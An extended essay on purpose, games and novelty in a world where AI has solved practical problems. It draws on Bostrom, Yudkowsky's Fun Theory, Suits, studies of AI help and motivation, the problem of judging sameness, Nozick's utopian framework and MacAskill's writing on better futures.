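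Bostrom's last reply is that other people and traditions can give a person something to do. A friend may want a present that you made by hand, or may need you personally to do something, which Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* calls the "gift of purpose". Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme case in which one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alters their own brain if necessary to keep the promise. The climber can then save someone from sadness, and the other person has the satisfaction of providing a purpose. The reviewer finds this gimmicky. Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty in 2002 with the partner's kingdom in EverQuest. A football World Cup gives people a purpose more naturally, since a whole country already cares about the result.

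Rituals are also hard to hand over to machines. Nobody can send a robot to fast on their behalf, and if a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can do it. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom calls relationships one of the more plausible remaining sources of purpose. A robot that replaced a parent might be better in some ways, but the exchange would end a relationship that parent and child valued, even if the robot looked identical and nobody noticed. He also expects some demand for human priests and politicians, because people may care that a human does those jobs.

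A machine can replace any method of getting a result, but it can't replace a particular person when that person is what somebody wants. Purposes of this kind preserve the need for other people, something to care about beyond oneself, and lasting consequences, since a friendship has a history. Of the five laws of fun that concern content rather than structure, four are about other people, so the least structural part of Fun Theory holds up best in a solved world. It holds up only while people want one another, and in a solved world they could remove that desire.

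### Suits on unnecessary obstacles

Artificial purpose can look like pretence when, for example, a climber could have reached the summit without climbing. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games belong at the centre of an ideal life. He defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In his longer definition, a player aims at some state of affairs that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid more efficient ways to achieve it, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and players accept the rules only because they make the activity possible. An article in the New Statesman (2019) points out that golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and that a mountaineer would refuse a helicopter ride.

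Suits imagined a Utopia without scarcity of any kind, where nobody needs to do anything, and concluded that games would be the only worthwhile activity left. Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, found a contradiction in this. Suits calls a method inefficient only if it uses more of some *limited* resource than the goal requires. He added that condition because a man who takes the long way home for no special reason doesn't seem to be playing a game. But Utopia has no limited resources, so no method is inefficient there. Rules then can't forbid efficient methods in favor of inefficient ones, and nobody can play.

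Suits might reply that games create their own scarcity, as card games do by limiting the number of aces. Erspamer and Ridge answer that this doesn't help, whichever goal is meant. If the goal is to get a ball in a hole, Utopians have unlimited means of achieving it and could move the ball by thought. If the goal is a good score at golf, a player can achieve it only by following the rules, so there is no quicker way for the rules to forbid.

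They suggest a repair by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who replaces inefficiency with difficulty. In his version, people accept the rules because they value the challenge. A hole-in-one from far away is as hard in Utopia as anywhere else if the player has to use a club.

A chosen obstacle is a real challenge because a task's difficulty depends on the means a person may use. A machine that can move a golf ball another way doesn't make anyone's swing more accurate. Even with a faster vehicle beside the track, a race can meet Yudkowsky's conditions, such as real rivals and a real chance of losing, and the runner lacks only a practical reason to reach the finish line.

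Changes to human bodies are a bigger threat. Astral Codex Ten imagines weightlifting after scientists have fully understood genes and training. A computer predicts exactly how much each lifter will lift in a year's time, and it is never wrong. The winner is then whoever follows the perfect programme most faithfully, and somebody loses the gold medal because they missed a session for their mother's funeral. If athletes have robot bodies, the richest buys the best one and wins. Sports could specify which bodies people may use, but this is harder than forbidding a helicopter, which is clearly separate from the climber. The reviewer worries that talent would then consist mostly of finding loopholes.

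### Why a corridor is worse than a helicopter

Suits's view seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's argument in *Harmful Options* that a visible shortcut spoils a challenge even for people who refuse the shortcut. Yudkowsky imagined a Devil who makes a person miserable just by offering wishes that the person always turns down. Yet the option of taking a helicopter to the summit doesn't seem to make climbers miserable.

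Yudkowsky's corridor is part of the game, so a player who uses it has finished the level, whereas someone who flies to the summit of Everest has not climbed it. Skyrim and Deus Ex also allowed the shortcuts that readers complained about. Suits's account therefore explains the corridor without supporting a general rule against shortcuts, which do the most damage when taking them would count as success.

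A private rule against using the corridor might not be enough to make it like the helicopter. The Skyrim player who kept the difficulty high had roughly such a rule and still felt tempted after every hard battle. A private rule is weak because the person who would break it can also repeal it. A rule shared with other players is stronger, since anyone who cheats would also have to fool or disappoint them.

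People also differ in how they feel about turning down options. One commenter on *Harmful Options* couldn't bear to watch a television series whose hero keeps passing up advantages. Another enjoyed a choice most when it came with many clearly bad alternatives, because rejecting them felt like an achievement. The second commenter might enjoy a climb more after refusing a helicopter ride to the top.

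None of this works when other people need the result. Unlike a summit, which matters very little to anyone except as something to climb, a cure matters to patients no matter how someone finds it. A medical researcher who turned down a machine's cure to preserve the challenge would be leaving patients sick, which is why Yudkowsky would buy the alien's cure for thirty dollars.

### Chess and Go

Chess has remained popular even though machines have played it better than people for decades. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. The pandemic and a popular television series contributed to this growth, so it doesn't show that engines made chess better.

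Chess players use engines to prepare and to analyse finished games, but regard anyone who consults one during a game as a cheat. Engines are always available, and this shared rule is usually enough to keep them from spoiling the contest. Climbers similarly don't count a helicopter ride to the summit as a climb.

Go had a more painful transition. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Lee retired three years later and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best human player, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat. Other professionals learned from the machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman Go programs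 appeared, the professionals made better decisions and tried new moves more often.

A stronger mind thus gave Go players more to learn, which should count as good under Fun Theory, but it took away Lee's hope of being the best player. Yudkowsky's law against competing with vastly superior minds fits Lee's experience but poorly fits that of most chess players, who never expected to be the best and lost much less when a computer surpassed the top humans.

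### Experiments on motivation

Schoolwork and office work usually have no shared rule of this kind, and most of the recent research is about tasks like these. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (Tran, Harper and Price, 2026) came close to testing Yudkowsky's corridor. The researchers interviewed 13 engineering students on an introductory programming course about how it felt to do assignments that AI could finish quickly. Nearly all said they preferred to learn through effort but were also tempted by the shortcut. Some set themselves limits that worked, while others used AI in ways that went against their own values.

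This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that an easier path can trouble people who don't want to take it. But 13 volunteers are a small sample, and most had used tools such as ChatGPT for their programming, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of merely knowing that the tools exist. The students also doubted whether programming would remain a useful skill, a worry that Everest climbers don't share because they aren't climbing to improve their job prospects.

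In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three larger randomised experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on what happens when people lose AI help. One group worked on a series of problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the other worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everybody three more problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping to measure giving up.

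| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers left out people who solved too few of the early problems, but weaker participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The second experiment tested participants beforehand to avoid this. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

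In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later skipped 13 per cent of the problems, compared with 5 per cent for those who had asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted answers may have differed from the others in ways the first test didn't detect. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. This would be a kind of hedonic treadmill for effort. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect fades by the next day.

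*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Bostrom's idea that AI could supply people with purposes. In the study, 470 people reflected on the past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while others received three that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals scored much higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. But people felt less ownership of these goals, by 1.38 standard deviations, and were less committed to them. Two weeks later, 72.8 per cent of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of the others. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their own abilities.

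A superintelligence might write goals that people would adopt more readily. If it did so by predicting exactly which goal each person would embrace, it would be steering them as precisely as the AI that gave away $250 did, and they would have less control even though they felt more ownership.

Even believing that a machine did the earlier part of a job can make people find their own part less meaningful. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI had. Those told it was AI found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, which only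 26 per cent of all participants did. The experiment measured only how people reacted to being told that AI wrote the slogans, since none of them worked with an AI.

AI can sometimes raise motivation. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, a randomised comparison of feedback on students' writing, found that intrinsic motivation averaged 4.61 in the control group, 4.90 with AI feedback and 5.16 with a teacher's feedback. The teacher apparently motivated students more because they felt more connected to the teacher. AI feedback may have helped because the students still did the writing. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that passive roles in early creative work can make people less satisfied, and that stronger writers may suffer more.

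### Enjoyment and worth

The experiments mostly measured effort, persistence and ownership, but someone who skips a fraction problem may still be enjoying themselves. Chess is better evidence about enjoyment, and it suggests that people can love an activity for decades after machines have surpassed them.

These findings don't settle whether an activity is worth doing. In a solved world, machines could fix low motivation directly by making people love fractions or feel that an AI's goals were their own. The findings therefore describe people with present-day emotions and are little evidence about people who can choose their emotions. If everyone can have as much enjoyment as they like, the remaining disagreement is about whether the things they enjoy are suitable things to enjoy.

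On that question, Hammerton sets Bostrom against the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. According to Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If human effort is entirely redundant, nobody can live such a life. Bostrom accepts the point, but asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good, which a solved world would make easier. Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't defend this view against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

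One can accept Fun Theory without agreeing with Metz. Yudkowsky denied that good works alone could make life in the Culture worth living, so he can't require everyone to be useful. He does require challenges to be real, and a chess game between two people is a real challenge even if both could consult an engine, as long as they don't.

Mathematical research is a harder case, because it is partly a game and partly a search for results that other people want. After a machine proves a theorem, a mathematician can still prove it herself without looking at the machine's proof, and learn as much as before. But she can't be the first to prove it, or give her colleagues something they lacked. Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might want to save some mysteries for later, like rare bottles of champagne, because ignorance could become scarce. Saving mysteries would preserve the pleasure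 of discovery, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to be useful, because the machine could have supplied the answer at any time.

### How far to keep machines out

The case for keeping machines out is strongest in contests that people have agreed to hold. The chess players' rule takes nothing from outsiders, and players can still learn from the engine. The study of personal goals supports similar restraint when an AI helps people plan their lives. The AI could ask questions that help people reflect, then let them write the goals themselves.

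These findings don't support Yudkowsky's preference for a Culture without Minds. People still play chess even though their phones can beat them, and a world without such machines would also lose the cures they provide. Most of the students Tran and colleagues interviewed already wanted to do their own work. They needed help sticking to that decision, which a locked tool or a promise to a friend could provide without taking the technology away from everyone else.

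Some challenges seem to need more distance from the machines. A climber may feel that Everest doesn't count if machines will catch anyone who falls. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines are absent and a fall can kill. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer liked this idea more than anything else in the book, but saw a problem with it. An injured climber in a crevasse may regret the choice and shout for rescue. If the machines come, other climbers know that the danger was never quite real, and if they don't, a person dies for a decision they no longer endorse. Climbers could agree on a safe word beforehand, but some would want a zone without one, and their society would have to decide whether to allow it. The reviewer counts such political arguments among the things people would still have to do in a solved world, even without scarcity.

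## Why a demand for novelty needs a judgment about sameness

Whether a person's thousandth cup of tea is a repetition depends on what counts as the same experience. A tea lover may notice a different leaf, different weather and different company each time, while a visitor sees only another cup of tea. Anyone who applies Yudkowsky's law that life should contain novelty therefore needs a rule for deciding when two experiences are the same.

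People can leave the rule vague in conversation, but it has to be exact when somebody tries to turn the good future into a number that a machine could maximise. *A Formula for Fun* (2026), a LessWrong essay that began as a joke and largely remains one, tries to do this. Its most useful part is its account of how the formula fails.

### The good future as one quantity

The essayist assumes that philosophers have already worked out which experiences are truly good, and uses "fun" to mean the amount of such experience at each place and time. One could judge a future by its total fun, by the number of different kinds of fun that ever occur, or by how fast fun grows. The essayist prefers counting kinds, and compares the laws of physics to a glass of fixed size that a good future fills.

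Simply adding up the value of lives leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Counting kinds avoids this conclusion only if people agree on what a kind is. The essayist therefore combines several wishes in one formula.

| Part of the formula | What it does |
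|---|---|
| Intensity | Counts how good each experience is, and gives the same delight more weight when it goes to someone who has less |
| Novelty weight | Multiplies the intensity, and shrinks as the experience gets closer to what has already happened |
| Floor | Looks at the average for the worst-off fraction of beings, to protect them from neglect |
| Ceiling | Looks at the average for the best-off fraction, so that some lives reach great heights |
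| Growth | Rewards a civilisation for enlarging the range of fun it has realised |
| Decline | Counts against lives that keep getting worse |
| Energy price | Charges for usable energy, since the reachable universe holds a fixed amount |

If a sunset has an intensity of 10, and by the thousandth sunset the novelty weight has fallen to 0.1, that sunset contributes 1.

Because the essayist may be wrong about what is good, the formula's outer layer scores each plan under many rival theories of value. It then blends the plan's average score with a more cautious score based on the theories under which the plan does worst. The best plan is the physically possible one with the highest blended score.

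### Four disasters

The essayist then kept every term as written and imagined an adversary who controls only the sameness rule. This adversary can cause at least four disasters without changing anything labelled as a value.

A coarse rule treats many different experiences as the same, so novelty soon runs out. The formula then favours a nearly empty universe, in which a handful of excellent experiences happen once each and the remaining galaxies go unused. Under the coarse rule, this future achieves all the value possible, but only because the rule counts so few experiences as distinct.

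A very fine rule for sameness treats almost everything as different, so the novelty weight never falls and the formula turns back into simple addition. The best future by that formula contains as many barely happy lives as possible, all so alike that the people living them couldn't tell the difference.

The adversary can also make the rule slightly incoherent, so that distances between experiences don't fit together as distances on a map do. A few experiences repeated in a cycle can then score as new every time.

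Finally, the rule can exaggerate the differences that take the least energy to produce. If it counts a change of wallpaper as a major novelty, the need to save energy pushes the machine towards changing wallpaper, and the universe fills with trivial variations that the rule counts as important.

A programmer could cause any of these disasters by accident, simply by choosing a convenient way to compare experiences.

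### Ten experiences, two rankings

A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose ten experiences are equally intense, and the first experience of each kind scores 10 points while every repeat scores 1. In a future called Mixed, a person has four of them: she watches a sunrise, proves a theorem, sings in a choir and comforts a friend. In a future called Dawn, she has the other six, all sunrises over different seas. The coarse rule treats all sunrises as one kind, while the fine rule treats a sunrise over a different sea as a new kind.

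| Sameness rule | Mixed | Dawn | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 × 10 = 40 | 10 + (5 × 1) = 15 | Mixed |
| Fine | 4 × 10 = 40 | 6 × 10 = 60 | Dawn |

The ranking reverses even though every sunrise feels as good as before. Most people would probably use the coarse rule, but a painter who studies light might not.

Treating similarity as a matter of degree would avoid the all-or-nothing choice. If each further sunrise is worth a fraction *d* of the first, Dawn scores 10 + 50*d* and overtakes Mixed when *d* passes 0.6. Dawn's score now changes smoothly with *d*, but someone still has to judge whether each further sunrise is worth more or less than 60 per cent of the first.

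Ecologists have the same problem when they measure the variety of species in a habitat. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical study of such measures, considers what happens when new genetic evidence splits one species into two equally common ones. One measure of diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two animals picked at random, where similarity is 1 for animals of the same species and 0 for wholly unlike animals. If three wholly unlike species make up 10, 30 and 60 per cent of a habitat, its diversity is about 2.2. Splitting the most common species into two equally common ones raises diversity to about 3.6 if the two are treated as wholly unlike, but only to about 2.3 if their similarity is 0.9.

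The second result is more sensible, since no animal has changed. But the figure of 0.9 depends on how ecologists compare the animals. They can use genetic data or diet, which may give different figures, and nobody has a comparable table for experiences.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 why we can't find the correct rule for judging sameness just by listing the features of two experiences and counting how many they share.

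Any feature defines a class of things, as "red" defines the class of red things. Each of *n* objects can be either in or out of a class, so there are 2^n possible classes, including the empty one. If two particular objects must both be in, only the other *n* − 2 can vary. Any two objects therefore share the same number of classes, 2^(n−2).

The ten experiences form 1,024 possible classes. Two of the sunrises appear together in 2⁸, or 256, of them, the same number as a sunrise and the proof of a theorem. Watanabe called this the *ugly duckling theorem*, because by this count a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

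No sensible person would use most of these classes to compare anything. One, for example, contains only the third sunrise and the choir. But excluding such classes means treating some features as more important than others, and the theorem shows that similarity depends on doing so. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that also covers "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In one common version, a thing is grue if people first examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Counting can't explain why "green" is a better category than "grue".

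Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), denies that the problem comes from having infinitely many properties, since the argument also works for finite numbers. He also doubts that a shorter list of genuine properties would help. On his analysis, one influential list leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other. He prefers to count every shared property but weight it by how natural or important it is, which allows a raven to resemble a magpie more than it resembles a writing desk.

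Goodman had already doubted that importance could settle how alike two things are. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) he describes luggage at an airport. A spectator notices the bags' shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. Each would sort the bags differently, and none would be wrong. Physical measurement doesn't always help, either. Middle C can sound more like the C an octave above it than like the D next to it, even though the D is closer in vibrations per second.

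Goodman also asks when two events count as the same, which is close to the question of novelty. If a man swats a fly and someone tells him to do that again, he could swat another fly or repeat the arm movement. Two performances are of the same symphony if they follow the same score, however different they sound. A pianist who plays one sonata for forty years is therefore repeating herself if we judge by the score, though perhaps not in any way she cares about when she plays.

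Goodman called similarity "as undependable as indispensable". He thought its meaning was clear enough in ordinary talk, where context shows which features matter. A formula for the whole future lacks that context unless someone supplies it.

### What a short wish leaves out

Two readers of the Fun Theory essays reached a similar point in 2009 by asking how much information a wish contains. One reader wished to understand all published science and mathematics, know every major book and film, and fall in love with the most compatible person in the world. The wish was about 330 characters long. English carries roughly one *bit* per character, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The wish therefore contains about 330 bits, enough to pick one possibility out of 2³³⁰, or about 10⁹⁹.

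The first reader suspected that the wish narrowed the future more than this. Another wish of about the same length, for ten mansions, a private army and ice cream without weight gain, seemed to narrow it much less. The second reader replied that the original wish would be far longer without the information already built into English and human concepts. "Compatible" is short only because speaker and listener already share much of that information. The first reader agreed that concepts multiply how much a wish can constrain the future, but thought that a person who relies on them understands less about what will happen.

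"Life should contain novelty" is only 27 characters long, but most of its meaning is in the rule for what counts as the same. A table of that rule would need one number for every pair of kinds, so ten kinds would need 45 numbers and a million kinds would need about 500 billion. People get by without such a table because they can judge a new pair when they meet it, and a machine would need the same ability.

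### Drawing the map to fit the values

MacAskill faces the same problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Most theories of what makes a population good imply that the best use of resources is to copy the most efficient happy life repeatedly. To avoid this, MacAskill imagines a map of all possible kinds of experience. Each good experience lights up its own place on the map and the places nearby, and no place can exceed a fixed brightness.

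In a simplified version with nine cells, copies of one kind of life can light at most six. If their total welfare is 60, the world scores 5.45, and ten times as much welfare raises the score only to 5.94. Varied lives can bring the score close to nine. But if a coarser rule merged all nine cells into one, every world would score below 1, and variety would not raise the score.

MacAskill explicitly treats the kinds and distances on his map as ethical notions, meant to capture "variety worth having", and leaves open whether an independent idea of similarity could support them. He designed part of the map to block the Repugnant Conclusion, since barely good lives may cover only a small area of it, however many there are. He also argues separately for this limit, on the grounds that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good versions.

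In his replies to critics, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill rejects a rule that treats every tiny difference as new. Under that rule, the ideal future could consist of almost identical lives with differently coloured objects in the background. A commenter answered that there may be enough distinct experiences for 10²⁰ barely good lives, all different, to outweigh 10⁷ excellent ones. MacAskill can deny this by giving those differences little weight. That is a reasonable way to describe one's values, but a measure of similarity chosen to fit those values can't be independent evidence that they are right.

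### Repairing the formula

*A Formula for Fun* proposes measuring novelty against everything already visited, instead of comparing experiences in pairs. This stops the endless cycle, because the first pass through three experiences covers their surroundings and later passes add no novelty. The proposal doesn't specify how wide those surroundings are, so a coarse rule can still produce the museum, and a fine one can still produce the near-duplicates.

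The essayist would also treat the sameness rule as uncertain, like the rest of ethics. A "lumper", who sees a thousand variations on a joy as one thing, and a "splitter", who finds each variation precious, would both judge the same future. This is the most promising repair because the splitter would object to the empty museum and the lumper would object to the endless near-duplicates. In the small example, Mixed scores 40 under both rules, while Dawn might score only 15, so a cautious judge picks Mixed.

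That result depends on which rules are considered. Suppose someone adds an absurd rule that treats all ten experiences as one kind. Mixed now scores 10 + 3 = 13 and Dawn scores 10 + 5 = 15, so a judge who looks only at each future's worst score will switch to Dawn. The essayist's version weights theories by how credible they are, so a rule that nobody believes would have less influence. But somebody must still decide how credible each rule is, and that person has much of the power that the adversary had.

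The last repair places value in the development of a lasting mind rather than in single experiences. The ten-thousandth child who learns to read counts fully, because that child has made real progress. Creating a mind just to feel one old joy adds almost no value. This answers the worry that a machine would create a billion new copies of someone so that each could see a first sunrise. The essayist concedes that an adversary could fake development in throwaway minds.

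It also adds a lot of content to the formula. Fischer's immortal, who rotates through old pleasures, isn't developing. An old woman with dementia who delights in a song may not be developing either. A formula that assigned almost no value to her joy would be hard to defend, and the floor for the worst-off wouldn't help her if she was happy.

The essayist notices that caution about the worst-off, about rival theories and about rival rules for what counts as the same all take the same mathematical form, and treats this as weak evidence that the formula is on the right track. The evidence may be even weaker, since someone who likes one mathematical tool will tend to use it on every problem.

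### Views that don't maximise anything

One commenter on the essay rejected treating rival ideals as operations on a quantity of fun. Virtue ethics, liberalism and moral theories based on duties don't naturally take that form. Some people care about the shape of a whole life or about projects a person keeps choosing, and others deny that people should first work out what is good and then carry it out. Even a happy person's happiness, the commenter added, isn't a sum of happiness in her atoms. Another commenter thought the essayist had skipped the hard part by assuming that people already know what counts as fun.

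The objection is fair against the formula but much weaker against Fun Theory. Under Yudkowsky's law, lives should contain novelty, but nobody has to produce as much of it as possible. The four disasters all come from maximising, because a machine that pushes a score as high as it can will seek out the cases the sameness rule gets wrong. A person deciding whether to take up the cello isn't maximising a score, so she needs only a rough idea of what would be new to her.

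### How much the constraint must contain

The least controversial case is a mind that replays one experience forever without any change. It needs almost no judgment, because every coherent rule counts the replays as the same. But if the replays differ slightly, for instance in the colour of a wall, a novelty constraint can exclude that future only if it includes the judgment that some differences don't matter. It must also include the judgment that others do, to avoid the empty museum.

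A rule that new ideas matter, and that new wallpaper usually doesn't, puts some limits on a good future, but far fewer than a blueprint would. It leaves room for mountaineers, mathematicians and people whose pursuits nobody has yet invented, and even for wallpaper designers, who may learn something from each pattern.

The people concerned could make most of the remaining judgments themselves. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to MacAskill's map on roughly the grounds that people work out what is worth caring about by living, so a planner can't write it down beforehand. Goodman's airport example supports the same conclusion. A climber can judge better than an official whether a second route up the same cliff is a new climb.

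Personal judgment can't settle every case, though. Peer might sincerely call each of his table legs new. Whether he still learns anything from them is partly a factual question, but whether the grain of the 162,329th leg is worth learning about is a question of value. If we always accept Peer's answer, the constraint excludes hardly anyone, but if we always accept someone else's, we enforce that person's taste.

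So the constraint fails as a target for a powerful machine, but it can still work as a check on a proposed future. A judge could write down several rules that thoughtful people defend, as the essayist suggests, and raise an alarm only when a future fails under all of them. A universe that replays one moment would fail under every rule. The tea drinker would fail under some and pass under others, so the judge should not raise an alarm about him.

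## Conditions on how a society chooses

A rule about novelty requires someone to judge whether the tea drinker is repeating himself, while a rule about how a society makes decisions can leave that question to him and his neighbours. The second kind of rule is still a structural constraint, but it applies to institutions rather than to the lives people lead under them. Its defenders hope that people who can argue, experiment and correct their mistakes will work out for themselves what makes a life good.

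### Worlds that anyone may leave

Robert Nozick developed an idea of this kind in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), his defense of a minimal state. He begins by supposing that a person can create any world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who would prefer a different world can create it and leave. Nozick calls a world an *association* if all its rational inhabitants may leave in this way, and an *east-berlin* if some of them may not. An association is *stable* if no member can imagine another association that they would rather join and believe would also be stable.

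In a stable association, no smaller group could make all its members better off by living without the rest. This rules out exploitation. Suppose ten people each produce 10 units of wealth a year, and one of them makes himself king and takes 5 units from each of the others. He then has 55 units and they have 5 each. The nine subjects could leave together and have 10 each, so the kingdom isn't stable.

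Nozick saw that a founder could get around the right to leave by imagining people who want nothing more than to be slaves in the founder's world. They could leave but never would. He therefore forbids founders to describe people in a way that implies such a preference, whether logically or through causes the founder knows about. If someone finds another loophole, he adds another proviso, which works only if the number of loopholes is finite. The programmer in Yudkowsky's story about the failed utopia took the same approach and reached 107 provisos. Nozick also admits that everyone in a world might sincerely accept an atrocious principle.

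He also doesn't prove that stable worlds exist. If a community of *n* people produced *n*² units and shared them equally, each person would get *n*. Everyone would gain by moving to a larger community, so no size would be stable.

### Filtering out failures

Since real people can't create worlds, Nozick's practical version is a society of many communities, which anyone may found or leave, and may join if the members agree. He names several dozen people, including Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Bobby Fischer and Emma Goldman, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them, and whether their shared utopia would be serene and secure or full of danger and chances for heroism. He finds it incredible that one society could suit everybody, so he would let communities answer these questions differently.

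Even if one society were best for everyone, Nozick doubts that people could find it by designing it, a method he calls a *design device*. He compares them to cavemen meeting to plan the best possible society for all time. A *filter device* starts with many candidates and removes the failures, so the people who build it need to know only what they want to reject. In Nozick's framework, people try out communities and then leave or change the ones they dislike. They can also retry a failed idea if conditions have changed.

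Fun Theory also acts as a filter, because its conditions exclude some futures without picking one. But Yudkowsky asks readers to judge lives they have only imagined, while Nozick relies on the judgment of people who have lived them.

Nozick doesn't require the communities themselves to be free. A community may restrict which books people read, and a commune may refuse to let members keep their own earnings. The communities don't have to be interesting either. Nozick leaves people "free to stagnate", so a village of contented table-leg carvers would meet his conditions.

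Nozick's framework therefore depends almost entirely on whether people can actually leave. He recognises that moving is difficult and that some communities will hide the alternatives from their members. It is also harsh to tell people to leave if they don't like a place when they have spent their lives there and it is now changing. He suggests that people joining a community could sign a contract promising them compensation for such changes. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another and enforce the right to leave, but he isn't sure what it should do when someone who wants to leave owes the community for their education. Children pose a harder problem because they need to learn what other ways of life exist, but their parents may not want them to know about, for example, a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

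Moving also filters out only the faults that people notice and dislike, so it does little about harm to outsiders or the absence of something valuable that nobody misses.

### Abundant futures that fall short

Unnoticed faults are central to *Better Futures*, the series of essays MacAskill published in August 2025. He supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives will be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise it by 2 points, to 10 per cent, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it by 72 points, to 80 per cent. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own estimates, but he isn't confident that improving good futures should come before preventing disasters, because improving them may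 be harder.

The argument depends on the 10 per cent figure. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a society could reach a great future without deliberately aiming for one. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this world might miss most of the value it could have achieved.

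Moorhouse and MacAskill make the claim exact by giving extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of either. So if the common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that happy world for certain. They concede that this isn't intuitive. They add that a gamble can be wrong to take even when it has the higher value, because it risks other people's lives.

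Their case rests on questions that the common-sense utopia leaves open. Its people might own conscious digital minds as if they were ordinary software. If they gave those minds the vote instead, they could soon be a small minority of voters. They might stay in one solar system when a galaxy was available. They might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Or they might turn themselves into "happiness machines", which live in bliss without autonomy or growth. That could be close to ideal if conscious experience is all that matters, but almost all the value would be lost if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. Many of these questions have no answer that is safe under every moral theory.

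History gives this some support. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and even the victims often didn't recognise them as wrong.

If value is a product of factors, one very low factor can ruin a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how rare great futures would then be by supposing that each factor takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. The table extends their five-factor example to fewer factors and adds the share of futures at least half as good as the best one in a thousand.

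| Number of factors | Average value of a future | Value exceeded by one future in 1,000 | Futures worth at least half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |

The average factor scores 0.5 in every row, yet good futures become rare as the number of factors grows. This result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If all five always rose and fell together, perhaps because wise societies get most things right, about 13 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as the best. One can also reject multiplying the factors, because many readers would consider a world of free and happy people with little variety somewhat worse rather than nearly worthless.

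The model therefore doesn't establish that great futures are rare, but the weaker claim that there may be a very important factor people could overlook is enough to justify caution. Future people might even make that factor harder to notice by altering their own preferences, and their children's, until they were satisfied with mediocre lives and, like Nozick's willing slaves, never wanted to leave.

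### A place to steer from

If nobody knows what the best future is, one response is to put society in a good position to find out. MacAskill calls such a position viatopia in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, the research nonprofit where he works. He compares it to high ground from which adventurers lost in the wilderness can survey the terrain, even if they don't know where they should end up.

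A note in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If that outcome is worth 1, a society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0.1 qualifies, because its expected value is 0.58, but a society certain to remain a pleasant place worth 0.4 does not.

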